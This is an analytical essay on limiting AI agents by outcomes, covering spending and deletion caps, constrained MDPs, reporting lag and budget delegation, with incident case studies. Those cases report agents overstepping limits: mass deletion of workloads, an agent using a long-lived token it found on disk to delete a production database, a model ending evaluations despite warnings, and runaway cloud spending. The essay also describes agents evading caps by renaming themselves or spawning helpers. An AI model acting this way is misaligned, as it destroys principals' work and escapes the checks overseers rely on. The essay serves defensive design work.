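# Limiting AI agents by outcomes: who measures, what the list leaves out, and what shows up late

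## What an outcome-level limit is

An outcome-level limit restricts the state of the world that an AI agent may bring about, whatever actions it takes. "Spend at most $500" is an example. The more familiar way to control software is the action-level permission, which names what a program may do, such as "may read this database". Outcome-level limits are appealing mainly because they leave the agent free to choose its means, but this freedom also creates a difficulty, because somebody then has to find out what the agent's choices did to the world.

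Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, writes in *Agent Safety is a Box* that an AI agent "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The main model is usually a large language model, and the tools are functions it can call to query a database, send an email or pay an invoice. Brooker adds that agents typically reach their goals through side effects like these. Earlier automation also had side effects, but a programmer had fixed the steps in advance and an auditor could read them. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that an agent works out its course of action while it runs, using its goal, observations, memory and available tools. An auditor therefore cannot inspect the plan before the agent starts work.

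### A procurement agent

Suppose a company assigns an agent to supply its data team with computing capacity and office goods. The company is the principal, the party the agent acts for. It sets three outcome-level limits. The agent may spend at most $5,000 a month, hold at most 20 servers at a time, and contact at most 10 outside systems a day (supplier portals, auction sites, other firms' agents). Within those limits, the agent decides whether to rent or buy, and when to haggle or switch suppliers.

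Action-level permissions for the same agent would instead let it search four specified catalogues and order from approved suppliers, but not sign contracts. Brooker gives a working rule of this type, which lets a refund agent call its refund tool if the amount is under $500. A gateway outside the agent checks every call against the rule, using only information in the call itself (who is calling, which tool, how much). To enforce the $5,000 limit, however, someone must know how much money has left the company's accounts by every route.

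A rule isn't outcome-level just because it includes a dollar figure. Ten $499 refunds would all satisfy Brooker's rule, even though they total $4,990.

Most designs use both kinds of control. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) lists the skills an agent may use separately from the resources it may consume. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime system for agents, makes the same separation. It describes a budget as a cap on how much otherwise allowed work may run, which "does not authorize that work". Having $4,000 left in June does not permit the procurement agent to buy a rival's customer list.

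### Why permissions alone fall short

The list of actions has no natural end. A designer who cannot foresee the agent's plan cannot write down its steps, and any list needs regular work to stay current. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which the AI company Anthropic wrote about its coding agent, describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody must configure each new capability.

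Actions that are each permitted can also break a policy when combined. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a case with two tools, one that queries a database and one that updates a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. The policy allows either alone but refuses the two in sequence, because the database records would flow out to an external site. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) give a purchasing example in *Compositional Policy Violations*. Company policy allows $100 per purchase and $250 per day, and an agent makes three purchases of $90. Each purchase passes, but the day's total is $270. They argue that a more accurate check on single purchases would not help, since no single purchase contains the information that the total is too high. The example is constructed, but that does not affect the arithmetic. It is less clear that the solution must be a limit on outcomes. *ToolGuardian*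 catches its case with a rule about sequences of actions, which works if somebody has anticipated the sequence.

The remaining option is to have a person approve every step. This is slow, and people do it badly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. In a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, the experimenters replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers caught it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because the testers were not working on their own code and Anthropic published the figures to support its own replacement for human approval, an automated classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. These caveats do less to explain the decline over a session.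 Users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of single prompts, which suggests that people review more carefully when asked about the direction of the work. The classifier removes the wait for approval, but it still reviews actions one at a time, so it may not block a long run of small orders that each look sensible.

### The five parts of a limit

A usable limit needs an outcome variable (the quantity it bounds), a threshold, a measurer, a time window, and a consequence for reaching the threshold. The measurer is the person, firm or system whose reading determines whether the variable has reached the threshold. The company might fill these in for the procurement agent as follows.

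| Outcome variable | Threshold | Measurer | Time window | At the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent | $5,000 | The company's bank | Calendar month | The bank declines further payments |
| Servers held | 20 | The cloud provider's inventory | Every moment | The provider refuses new rentals until the agent releases a server |
| Outside systems contacted | 10 | The company's network gateway | Each day | The agent pauses and a manager decides |

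An outcome-level limit depends on who measures the outcome, which people tend to take for granted when they argue about the threshold. In *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, one budget covers tokens (the units of text a language model processes), tool calls and dollars. The software that runs the agent can count only tokens and calls. It has no information on model prices, so the application built on top has to report the dollars. Even a correct report may not stop the run, as happened in version 0.0.3, where the run continued after the dollar budget had run out. The next version fixed this fault. When an agent hands work to another agent, *Concordat* takes the helper's allowance out of the parent's, so the two cannot spend the same money twice.

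The period over which an outcome is measured determines which harms the measurement detects. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency's list of national air-quality standards, the *NAAQS Table*, has two health limits for fine particles: an annual mean of 9.0 micrograms per cubic metre, and a 24-hour level of 35, judged at the 98th percentile of days. Both are averaged over three years. A city whose air is clean except for a few weeks of heavy smoke every year can pass the annual limit and fail the daily one.

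*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, treats an exhausted budget as the point where an agent must stop, escalate to a person or roll back its changes. The choice matters because, while refusing a 21st server is harmless enough, declining a payment halfway through a two-part purchase may leave the company with one part that is useless without the other.

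### The constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, has an exact form for limits of this kind. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit it to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. At each step t the world is in a state sₜ and the agent takes an action aₜ. It receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To this standard picture the constrained version adds cost functions C₁ to Cₘ, each with a threshold dᵢ. The problem is then to choose the policy π that will

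maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ for every i from 1 to m.

E is the expected value, the average over everything that might happen under the policy, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later steps. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that keep the expected total of each cost at or below its threshold.

Dollars fit this well. C₁ is the amount the agent pays at each step, d₁ is 5,000, and γ is 1 over a fixed number of steps, because a lower γ would count a dollar spent late in the month as less than a dollar. The company also wanted to limit how many servers the agent holds at once, which a sum over time does not express. Adding up the servers held each day gives server-days, so 60 servers for one day would count the same as 2 servers for thirty days.

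### Averages, every state, and penalties

Because the constraint is on an expected value, it allows some months to exceed the limit if others fall far enough below it. A policy that spends $2,000 in nine months out of ten and $30,000 in the tenth averages $4,800 a month. It satisfies an expected monthly limit of $5,000, even though it spends six times the limit in the tenth month.

The stricter alternative requires the limit to hold in every state the agent reaches. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) surveys methods that bound a quantity at each step, which suits the 20-server limit if that quantity is the number of servers held. For money, the natural version requires that the running total never exceed the budget, with probability 1. McMahan and Zhu (2023) study this version in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and argue for it by noting that "a car cannot run on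 expected or future gas". They prove that a policy that is optimal under a limit on average spending can exceed the anytime limit by any amount. Tightening the average budget to prevent this can produce a policy that is arbitrarily poor at its task. The agent also has to track what it has spent so far, or it must choose between needless caution and the risk of a breach. Finding the best policy is at least as hard computationally as the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items under a weight limit.

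A penalty works differently, because the agent can accept it and carry on. Suppose the procurement agent earns 10 points of reward per server and the company, instead of setting a limit, deducts a fixed number of points for each. If the deduction is 9, the agent takes every server on offer, and if it is 11, the agent takes none. At exactly 10, the agent has no reason to prefer 20 servers to any other number. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that in some problems no fixed penalty, not even the break-even one, leads to the solution that the limit would have given. On accountability, they note that raising a threshold visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty weight relaxes it just as much but can look like routine tuning.

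Penalising only the excess over 20 helps, but a quadratic penalty still leaves the agent above the limit. If the penalty has weight ρ, the agent maximises 10n − ρ(n − 20)², and the best n is 20 + 5/ρ, which gives 25 servers at a weight of 1 and 21 at a weight of 5. *CSPO* (2026) notes that, for a quantity that varies continuously, such a smooth penalty typically matches the limit only as its weight grows without bound. A large enough reward can also outweigh an impact penalty, which penalises an agent for changing the world in general.

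Kushwaha and colleagues describe a common training method that increases a penalty while the policy exceeds the threshold and reduces it when the policy is below it. Companies that deploy language-model agents mostly use a cruder method, in which they tell the agent its remaining budget and let outside software halt it when the budget runs out. Ye and Tan rely on the outside software for enforcement, since language models often exceed a tight budget that exists only in their instructions.

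### Within the limit and still harmful

Each of the procurement agent's limits can hold on paper while the company suffers the sort of harm it meant to prevent.

The reading may be wrong. For example, the agent might open a second account with a supplier to get a new-customer discount. The measurer adds up spending by account, finds $4,000 in each, and reports no breach, though the company has spent $8,000. Kurady and colleagues note that complete records do not prevent this error if the measurer groups them under the wrong headings. A correct reading can also soon become outdated. In their insurance example, a check compares $210,000 of past losses with a $250,000 threshold and passes the account. A later document adds $75,000, but the check is not repeated. Similarly, the procurement agent could place a $4,600 order that clears the limit before $900 of shipping and customs charges arrives.

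The harm may be unlisted. Suppose the agent cancels the maintenance contract on the company's backup system to save money. Spending goes down, the server count stays the same, and the agent contacts one outside system. All three readings are accurate and well within bounds. The loss of working backups is an unlisted effect, a consequence that matters to someone but is not among the outcome variables. The cancellation that caused it also made the dollar reading look better.

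The harm may also come late. In March the agent signs a three-year lease with no payments for the first three months and $9,000 a month after that. Dollars spent is on the list of limited variables, and the bank's reading of zero is correct in March, April and May. In June the bank declines the payment, as it should, but the company still owes the money. A limit on dollars committed would have stopped the lease at signing, so some late harms result from a poor choice of variable. Others, such as cheap disks that fail in their third year, are harder to catch this way.

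Two delays can make a reading late. The reporting lag is the time between a change in the world and its appearance in the measurer's reading. The effect lag is the time between an action and the change it causes. If the agent rents a server on Monday and the provider bills for it on Wednesday, the reporting lag is two days and there is hardly any effect lag, because the company owes the money from Monday. The lease has an effect lag of three months, because the first payment falls due three months after the signature, but hardly any reporting lag, because the bank records each payment at once.

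Reporting lag causes overshoot, the amount by which a variable passes its limit before the agent stops. If an agent spends $400 an hour and its meter runs a day behind, it can spend another $9,600 after passing a $5,000 limit. Language models have a small lag of this type because the number of tokens a call used is available only when the call ends. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. Better metering shortens the lag, and a reservation can work around it. *Agent libOS* sets aside the most that an operation could use before starting it, then settles the account afterwards. This requires a known maximum and protects only the account. If the bookkeeping fails after a payment has gone out, the failure does not reverse the payment.

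Faster meters don't reduce effect lag. When the agent buys the cheap disks, nothing has failed yet, so there is nothing for an instrument to detect. A limit meant to stop the purchase has to rely on a prediction of what the purchase will lead to.

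## Caps on deletions inside Anthropic's engineering systems

*Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026), a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, described how a cleanup agent at Anthropic deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds. Malhotra works on the team that maintains Anthropic's continuous integration, the systems that automatically build and test engineers' code. The workloads were programs running on a shared cluster of machines, belonging to roughly 20 engineers. The agent had listed the workloads it judged no longer useful and was preparing to delete them when one stage of its pipeline produced an empty result. The filter that should have selected the unused workloads disappeared, so the deletion matched everything. Some of the lost workloads were long-running training jobs, and Malhotra said some of these may have had no checkpoint, a saved copy from which training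 can resume.

The agent stayed within its permissions. It was using Malhotra's access token, a credential that proves who is calling (unrelated to a language model's tokens), and Malhotra had permission to delete all of those workloads.

### An old bug with new causes

A filter of this kind is a list of conditions, such as "owner is Ana" and "status is finished", and it matches every item that meets all of them. If no conditions are left, no item can fail one, so the filter matches everything.

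This kind of bug predates AI agents. Google's *Emergency Response* describes automation that was meant to retire one small server installation. It passed an empty filter to the machine database, so the machines in all such installations worldwide were sent to have their disks wiped. Engineers needed three days to restore most of the capacity. Ding (2022), in *How to Not Destroy Your Kubernetes Clusters*, describes a similar case on Kubernetes, the software that Malhotra's cluster also runs. A test engineer created a load balancer with a name longer than 63 characters and then deleted it. The standard software library could not handle the long name and returned an empty filter, so the program that managed load balancers deleted every service in a cluster of 2,000 machines. Full recovery took about five hours.

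Even if a programmer fixes a faulty filter, an agent can reach the same result another way. Anthropic reports that when a researcher asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to end one evaluation, the model took down all similar evaluations that any user was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. A limit on how much can be removed works even if nobody foresaw the cause. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) explains that Google's accidents had different root causes but the same mechanism of destruction, so Google put a central check in front of the machines. That check has run since 2009.

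### A cap that refills

Removing the agent's permission to delete would have prevented the incident, but Malhotra objects that the agent will eventually have a legitimate deletion to make, and a person will then have to press Enter for it. A neighbouring team instead set a fixed hourly cap on deletions for each kind of resource (such as jobs or storage volumes) in each namespace, a named section of the cluster. The cluster checks every request before carrying it out. Requests within the cap need no approval, and the cluster rejects the rest until the allowance refills. People can bypass the cap in exceptional cases, but the bypass does not work inside an agent's session, so the agent has to ask a person to run the command.

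The cap limits the number of deletions, which the cluster counts. The cluster counts each deletion before allowing it, so the count is never late and deletions can't exceed the cap. The cap is only roughly a limit on outcomes, though, because it counts one kind of action. An agent that overwrites a job's data destroys work without making a deletion request.

Suppose the cap is 30 deletions an hour. The burst ran at about 2.2 a second, so the cap would have stopped it after 14 seconds, with 170 workloads still running. But if nobody intervened and the agent tried again each hour, all 200 would be gone six hours after the start. Over a week the cap allows 30 × 24 × 7 = 5,040 deletions. An agent that goes wrong at 6 p.m. on a Friday can make 1,890 of them by 9 a.m. on Monday. The cap slows the damage, and how many workloads it saves depends on how soon somebody checks. The same is true of Perot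 and Schulman's example of a rule that lets automation retire at most 1% of a data centre's load balancers per hour. At 1% of the original number each hour, they would all be gone in 100 hours.

Lowering the cap also slows legitimate cleanup. At 30 deletions an hour, clearing 200 finished jobs takes six hours. Adding a second cap over a longer window would be a better fix. If the company allowed 30 deletions an hour and 300 a week, the agent could still work at its usual pace on most days, and the weekly maximum would fall from 5,040 to 300.

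Counting deletions separately for each namespace creates another gap. The 200 workloads belonged to about 20 engineers, or 10 each on average. If each engineer's workloads sat in a separate namespace, a cap of 30 per namespace would have allowed all 200 deletions. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the loop after a few tens of workloads. That estimate holds only if the workloads were concentrated in a few namespaces or the limit counts the agent's deletions across all namespaces.

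### Alarms on totals

A refilling cap mainly gives people time to respond, so someone has to learn that there is a problem. Malhotra uses tripwires for this purpose. These are alarms on the total amount of some activity. They don't block the activity, and Malhotra compares them to smoke detectors.

The talk's example is an agent that investigates failed test jobs. The team tracked how many investigations it opened per hour, and one morning the number rose far enough above normal to trigger a page to the on-call engineer. Each investigation looked reasonable because a job had failed, but most were redundant because dozens of the jobs had failed with the same error, caused by a single infrastructure fault. The team then added guidance to the text the agent reads before starting work, telling it to look for a shared cause first. When the pattern recurred, the agent did so. Malhotra reports that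 one such sentence works about 80% of the time, which is good enough for preventing redundant investigations but too low for preventing deletions.

Perot and Schulman describe an automatic version, in which Google's service can stop approving upgrades to network switches if recent upgrades have left switches broken. This comes closer to measuring the outcome than counting upgrades does, but it only works for damage that shows up quickly.

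### Loud errors, silent errors and the undo test

Malhotra's team sorts actions by how noticeable a mistake would be. Its test-quarantine service can skip an unreliable test so that it doesn't hold up other work, and can restore the test later. If the agent wrongly restores a test, builds fail and a person can easily skip it again. If the agent wrongly skips one, every check can still pass while a real bug goes into production. The agent may therefore restore tests, but only the engineer on call may skip them.

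This is an action-level permission, but the team chose it by considering how the outcome would be measured. A wrong restoration is reported soon, while a wrong skip may go unreported for months and also disables the check that would have revealed the bug.

An error that people notice quickly can still be permanent. The owners of 200 missing workloads will notice, but they can't recover an unsaved training run. Malhotra therefore adds an undo test, based on whether the agent can restore the previous state by itself and how much damage a mistake would do. If the agent can undo the action and the possible damage is acceptable, the system logs the action and lets it proceed. Otherwise a second party has to approve it. For example, an agent may turn a new feature on for all staging and internal traffic, watch for bug reports and turn it off again. To release the feature to customers, it needs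 someone else to use a separate production key.

Whether an action can be undone may depend on the route the agent takes. In 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, and the backups stored with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that this took a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, and caused a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that customers who deleted data through the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent had found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call an older programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway later recovered the data, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour window for deletions made through the programming interface.

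An undo window helps only if someone reports the deletion before the window closes. Customers notice a missing production database within minutes, but a 48-hour window doesn't help if an agent deletes an archive that nobody opens until the annual audit.

### Why the agent must not name itself

Any per-agent limit depends on knowing which agent is calling. If the agent fills in its own name on each request, it can use up the allowance for "Sachin", then call itself "Sachin two" and get a new one, so with ten names it could make 300 deletions an hour under a cap of 30.

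Malhotra's solution sends every outgoing request through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and everything it calls. The proxy holds the real credentials and adds the agent's identity and a session number to each request. When the agent starts a job, the cluster attaches this information to the job as a label, and any jobs launched by that job inherit the label. The agent cannot edit the label, which prevents one way of falsifying the records that a limit relies on.

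Counting deletions per namespace makes it harder for an agent to evade the cap by changing its name, because every deletion counts no matter who makes it. The cluster still needs a trustworthy way to identify who is acting, both to deny agents the bypass that people can use and to total each agent's deletions across namespaces. That total would catch an agent that makes 10 deletions in each of 20 namespaces.

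It is less settled whether agents should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that the company's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, gets a restricted token for each session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own access. The article leaves the question open for agents in general. In the deletion incident, the agent inherited all of Malhotra's permissions.

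### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

An agent could also multiply its allowance by delegating. If each new helper starts with 30 deletions, an agent with ten helpers has 300 more, even when every identity is correct. Ye and Tan address this problem for computing resources. Their contract has seven parts, written C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ): the inputs, the required outputs, the skills the agent may use, the resource limits, the time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions that end the contract early. Unlike the deletion cap, the resource budget does not refill. In their motivating case, two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a bill of $47,000. That averages about $178 an hour, so a refilling cap of $200 an hour might never have stopped them.

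For delegation, Ye and Tan use what they call a conservation law. For every resource r,

Σⱼ cⱼ(r) ≤ B(r),

where cⱼ(r) is the amount that agent j consumes and B(r) is the budget for the whole system. The agent in charge enforces this as in *Concordat*, by taking each helper's allowance out of its own. It keeps back a reserve, typically 10 to 15%, and helpers that finish early return what they did not use. Under the same rule, an agent with 30 deletions could give 10 to each of two helpers and keep 10.

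Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics, with one agent searching, a second analysing and a third writing the report. They found no violations, but this is weak evidence because the software checks the sum when it hands out the allowances, so a correct program will never produce a violation. Consumption is harder to control. The agent mentioned earlier that overran its token budget was part of this experiment. It overshot by 16,000 tokens, and a 15% reserve on the system's 100,000-token budget would have covered only 15,000.

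In another experiment, a pair of agents worked on 70 programming problems, one writing code and the other testing it. With a contract, they had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision and regular messages about the remaining budget. Without a contract, they had no token limit and up to six rounds.

| | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
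| Variance of tokens used | 5.29 billion | 10.1 million |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Token use fell by 90%. The success rate also fell, by the equivalent of five problems out of 70. This drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss.

The token cap cannot have produced the saving. Given the average and variance in the contract condition, none of the 70 runs can have used as many as 30,000 tokens, so none reached the 50,000-token cap. The saving must have come from the other limits or from the messages about the budget. A test by Ramp Labs, a company research group, gives some reason to doubt that the messages were responsible. Ramp Labs put a live budget counter in the instructions of coding agents from several model families. In more than 14,000 messages the agents never referred to the budget,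 and neither their average spending nor their success rate changed meaningfully. The limit on rounds is a likelier explanation, particularly if a few very long runs account for most of the tokens used without a contract, as the huge variance among those runs suggests.

### What a count misses

Ye and Tan's example budgets cover tokens, calls, rounds, searches, computing time and money, all of which measure what an agent uses. An agent can destroy a lot while using little of any of them. A cap on deletions comes closer to measuring harm, but it counts every deletion equally. One call deleted the PocketOS database and its backups, and a cap on calls would have counted it as 1. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That would also have counted as 1, even if the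 job belonged to someone else.

Deleting 30 scratch jobs that have each run for five minutes on one processor loses 2.5 processor-hours of work. Deleting one training job that has run for 30 days on 64 processors without a checkpoint loses 46,080. The cap of 30 deletions an hour stops the agent from deleting a 31st scratch job, but it lets the agent delete the training job as one of the first 30.

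A better variable to limit would be the work that a deletion destroys, measured for each job as the number of processors multiplied by the hours since the last checkpoint. A limit of 100 processor-hours would let the agent delete hundreds of scratch jobs but prevent it from deleting the training run. It would also give the agent a reason to save a job before deleting it, since a fresh checkpoint brings the lost work close to zero.

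This variable is harder to measure than a count. A job's running time and processor count are available from the cluster, but the time of its last checkpoint has to come from the training program or its owner. Even after the incident, Malhotra could say only that some of the deleted training jobs may not have had a checkpoint.

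## Cloud spending caps and the DN42 bill

A cap on cloud spending is harder to enforce than Anthropic's cap on deletions, because the provider usually calculates the cost after the customer has used the service. In May 2026, an AI agent ran up a $6,531.30 bill at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in about a day. Volunteers estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

### A scan of a hobby network

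*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) gives the fullest account. DN42 is a network where volunteers practise running the routing technology of the internet's backbone. On 9 May, an account named JertLinc3522 introduced itself there as an AI agent whose user wanted it to join and index the network. The agent asked an administrator to register it, because its instructions did not let it write code in git repositories (shared stores of code). It added that its AWS key would expire the following week. The volunteers closed the request and referred the agent to the registration guide.

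The operator had restricted where the agent could write code but not what it could buy. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent had full access to the AWS account. It decided that the scan needed five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a network connection of 22.5 gigabits per second, plus load balancers and other services. It put these in a template, a file AWS uses to build a set of resources, and applied the template repeatedly, so AWS built duplicates. The operator noticed the charges on a credit card about a day later, and AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

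Kelly, in a blog post for the software company Waxell, points out that the story rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements. Lan Tian writes that the volunteers silently agreed to waste the agent's tokens and AWS money, partly by making it send data out of Amazon's network, which AWS charges for. They may therefore have caused some of the $6,531.30 bill. Strangers who deal with an agent can deliberately push up its costs, so its operator can't assume that spending will stay near the cost of the task.

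### How AWS measures spending

AWS charges for most services by use. Each service measures use in its own units, such as hours of server time or gigabytes of outgoing data, and a billing system converts these into dollars. A customer can set a threshold in AWS Budgets, which compares the billing data with it and sends an alert if spending exceeds it.

According to AWS's guide, Budgets updates its information up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. AWS refreshes the billing data on a separate schedule and promises only to do so at least once a day. It warns that, because of this reporting lag, customers' spending may pass the threshold before any notice arrives.

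AWS sends an alert on actual spending only once per budget period, so a customer with a monthly budget who overlooks the email on the 3rd gets no reminder from that alert until the next month. An alert on forecast spending could come earlier, but AWS needs about five weeks of usage data to make a forecast, which a new account opened for an agent doesn't have.

### Alerts and hard limits

An alert notifies someone that spending has reached a threshold, while a hard limit blocks further spending. AWS Budgets has an option between the two, which can automatically withdraw a user's permission to create resources. But this action relies on the same delayed data as the alert, and servers already running continue to cost money.

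A budget action can also shut servers down, but AWS restarts or replaces any that belong to an auto-scaling group, which keeps a set number of servers running. To prevent this, the customer needs a second action that removes the permissions the group uses. AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* gives a similar warning about Elastic Beanstalk, which runs web applications for customers and relaunches any resources they stop.

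In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a student who received an £11,550 bill from Google Cloud makes the same complaint as Amazon's customers, that budget alerts are not hard limits.

Companies that sell access to language models can come closer to a hard limit, because they run the model and count the tokens themselves. In 2025, according to its documentation, Anthropic set a monthly spending limit for each tier of customer, and a customer who reached it had to wait for the next month or qualify for a higher tier. OpenAI sold prepaid credit, but warned on its help pages that access might continue after the credit ran out, leaving a negative balance. Neither limit would have covered the DN42 agent's servers, which it bought from a different company.

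Hard limits can also cause damage. If an agent shares an account with a company's website, cutting off the account takes down the website. Stored data costs money for as long as it exists, so ending all charges would mean deleting it. Billing errors also do more harm when they trigger a shutdown. nocode.tech describes an AWS pricing error that sent thousands of developers false and alarming bill notices. With automatic shutdowns, each of those notices would have caused an outage. Giving each agent a separate account, as InfoQ recommends, at least confines the damage to that agent's work.

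### How far spending can pass a cap

Suppose an agent's spending reaches a cap of B dollars. At that moment the billing data still shows an older, lower figure. It shows B only after a reporting lag of L hours, and somebody then needs another S hours to stop the agent and everything it has started. If the agent spends v dollars an hour throughout,

final spending = B + v × (L + S).

The second term is the overshoot. If the rate varies, v is its average over those hours, and using the highest possible rate gives an upper bound.

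The DN42 agent spent $6,531.30 in about 24 hours, or $272 an hour. At that rate it would have passed a $100 cap after 22 minutes. With a reporting lag of 24 hours and an hour to shut everything down, it would have spent $100 + $272 × 25, or about $6,900. The actual bill was lower because the operator happened to see the card charges sooner. With a lag of 8 hours and an instant shutdown, the bill would still have been about $2,280.

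Lowering the cap barely helps. A $10 cap would have saved $90 of the $6,900. To keep the bill under $500 with a 25-hour delay, AWS would have had to send the alert before the agent started work.

The average rate probably understates the danger, because each new copy of the template added to the hourly cost. If the rate climbed steadily from zero, it reached $544 an hour by the end of the day, and a second day of the same growth would have cost about $19,600. The expiry of the agent's key the next week would not have stopped the charges, because an expired key prevents an agent from starting new servers but doesn't shut down the ones already running.

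A late alert can be good enough when money is spent slowly. Hsu, an engineer who was paying a surcharge for running outdated cloud software, reports that an AWS Budgets alarm caught the overspending at about $29. At $1 an hour, a full day's delay costs only $24.

### The ledger agent

Some agents spend far faster than the one on DN42. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, describes an agent that spent about $50,000 in under an hour. The details here come from Churchill (2026), *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, which draws on that report and on Pogorelec (2026), *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. No attacker was involved. A global financial company had assigned the agent to reconcile errors in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record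 failed. It kept trying new corrections and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to paid services.

Thieves can also run up large bills quickly. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run language models. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that some victims of such theft have been charged more than $100,000 in a day.

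The table shows the formula's results for three of these cases, based on the average rate in each and the assumption that the spending continued until somebody stopped it.

| Case | Spending per hour | Overshoot after 24 hours | After 8 hours | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 agent | $272 | $6,531 | $2,177 | $45 |
| Agency's stolen keys | $583 | $14,000 | $4,667 | $97 |
| Ledger agent | $50,000 | $1,200,000 | $400,000 | $8,333 |

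The ledger agent's figures are low estimates, because it took less than an hour to spend the money. It would have passed a $1,000 cap in 72 seconds. Keeping the overshoot below $100 would have meant reading the total and stopping the agent within about seven seconds, which is too fast for any method that waits for a person.

### Paying or reserving in advance

With a prepaid balance, the customer pays first and the provider stops serving when the money runs out. Usage is still reported late, but prepayment can change who pays for the overshoot. If the provider can't bill for use beyond the balance, it covers that cost itself and has a reason to meter faster. If it records the excess as a negative balance, the customer still owes the money. In the DN42 case, AWS chose afterwards to give up about 71% of the bill, but the operator could not have counted on that.

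A prepaid balance also doesn't limit spending if the account tops up automatically or if the user can open more accounts. Mandiant has observed attackers registering accounts automatically and pooling them to get around billing restrictions.

*Agent libOS* avoids the lag by reserving an operation's maximum cost in advance. The ledger agent's calls cost about $3.33 each, so a $1,000 cap checked before every call would have stopped it after about 300 calls, or 2% of the number it made. Churchill argues for this kind of check and adds that an agent should stop and ask for help when a tool fails.

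Reserving money for servers is harder. If each of the large servers costs $2 an hour, running five for a day costs $240, so a $500 limit would allow the agent to apply its template twice and block the third attempt. But AWS also charges for outgoing data, and five connections of 22.5 gigabits per second can send about 50,600 gigabytes an hour. At 5 cents a gigabyte, that could add about $2,530 an hour, or more than $60,000 a day, so a system that reserved the maximum possible charge would block even the first use of the template.

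That refusal would have been right for DN42, but the same rule would block many ordinary jobs that use only a small fraction of their network capacity. Limiting the data as well solves this. If the agent asks for five servers and at most 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing data, the reservation is $290, and the system has to cut off the traffic at 1,000 gigabytes. The cutoff would also have limited what the volunteers could add to the bill.

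### Controlling launches instead of dollars

There is a good case for watching server requests instead of dollars. AWS logs a request to start a server within minutes, while the server's cost may take a day to appear in the billing data. The request includes the type and number of servers, so anyone with a price list can predict the spending before it happens. Blocking the request prevents any overshoot because the server never starts. InfoQ reports that Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, advises blocking expensive server types, sending an alert when anyone launches a large one, and using budgets only as a safety net.

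These are action-level controls, and in the DN42 case they would have worked better than any budget AWS offered. An alert after five minutes and an automatic shutdown five minutes later would have limited the overshoot to about $45. A block on large servers would not have hindered the scan, which didn't need them. Such a list only has to exclude machines far too big for the task, so the usual objection to permissions, that nobody can list in advance what an agent will need, has little force here.

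The formula also shows why the block works. With a $100 cap and a 25-hour delay, the final bill stays within $500 only if the agent spends at most $16 an hour. Restricting the server types lowers the spending rate v, which makes the slow budget alert useful again.

But blocking large servers doesn't limit how many small ones an agent can start, and this agent tended to start duplicates. The operator would also have needed a cap on the number of servers held. That is an outcome-level limit, but AWS can check it when a server is launched. The list of blocked items also needs updating. Before the theft at the small agency, AWS had removed a setting that required customers to switch on each language model, so the stolen keys worked with all of them. The agency had planned to use only one cheap model and expected a bill under $100.

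Launch alerts would have helped less with the ledger agent. Five huge servers stand out in a hobbyist's account, but the ledger agent made thousands of calls of a kind it may have needed for its normal work. Only the number of calls was unusual, so the company needed a running total. It needed to check that total before each call, because even ten minutes of calls would have cost it $8,333.

An alert about a launch also has to reach someone who can act on it. If the operator is asleep for eight hours, an alert that arrives in five minutes is no better than billing data that arrives in eight hours. The action-level control is much faster only if software responds automatically.

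### What a dollar cap would have missed

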